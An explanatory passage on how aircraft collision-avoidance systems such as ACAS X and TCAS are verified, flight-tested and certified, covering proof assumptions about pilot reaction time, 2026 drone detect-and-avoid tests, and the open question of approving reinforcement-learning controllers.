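Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, the intruder stays level and the ownship receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 ft per minute. The pilot reacts after 5 s and accelerates at a quarter of gravity. The ownship then needs about 10.6 s to gain 100 ft, so the instruction is safe if at least that much time remains before the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. A pilot who takes 8 s to react needs 13.6 s. If 12 s remain, the instruction is safe according to a proof that assumes a 5 s reaction, but the slower pilot would still have an NMAC.

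The theorem gives engineers a condition to check the ACAS X table against, but it doesn't prove that the table always gives safe instructions. An instruction that fails the condition may be a fault, or the system may be relying on a stronger instruction a few seconds later, so someone has to examine each case. The 2021 work makes the model more realistic by letting the two pilots decide independently, but the guarantee may still not apply if there are sensor errors or a pilot acts outside the assumed limits.

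Similar tools can check neural networks. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that a network always recommends going up when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Such a proof rules out one kind of bad advice, but the designer has to think of the property first.

### Flight tests and approval in 2026

Flight tests show whether the simulator resembles reality, but they can't measure how often a good system fails. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major rounds of development tests. Even if none had led to an NMAC, the team could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the rate in similar encounters was below about 1%. The scripts also kept the aircraft safely apart. The tests did reveal performance problems and supply data for correcting the simulations. A later nine-month trial across the US led to changes in the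 traffic alerts and tracking.

Monitoring after approval can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. TCAS used to announce "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when a pilot needed to climb or descend more slowly. European monitoring found that an unexpectedly high number of pilots did the opposite, according to Espindle and colleagues. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

Two US companies reported flight tests of drone systems in the first half of 2026, both using ACAS X:

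- By April, Reliable Robotics had finished detect-and-avoid tests for the FAA, AVweb reported. It flew scripted encounters around Hollister Municipal Airport in California to study how ACAS X's alerts and guidance change near an airport. The company gave the data to two RTCA committees that are working on standards.
- By June, Vigilant Aerospace had tested a system that sends avoidance commands directly to a drone's autopilot, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system*. The company is developing it to support the standards RTCA DO-365C and ASTM F3442-25.

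Neither report gives miss distances or failure rates, so the tests show progress towards approval but not how much safer the drones are.

For airliners, approval begins with a shared technical standard from RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Regulators then tell manufacturers how to meet it and approve the equipment for particular aircraft types. For ACAS Xa, the standard is DO-385A and the FAA order for manufacturers is TSO-C219. Meeting a standard doesn't guarantee protection in every situation. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS worked as intended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C.

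It is unconfirmed whether any regulator has approved a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart in everyday operations. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues described two accepted systems, TCAS and ACAS X, and expected systems with neural networks to need new certification processes. Stroeve points out that Europe's first guidance on machine learning in aviation, published in 2023, didn't yet cover reinforcement learning. ACAS X is the most similar approved system, because it was built with dynamic programming, which also maximises a reward. However, engineers can inspect its lookup table, and regulators have had years of simulations and flight tests to judge it by.
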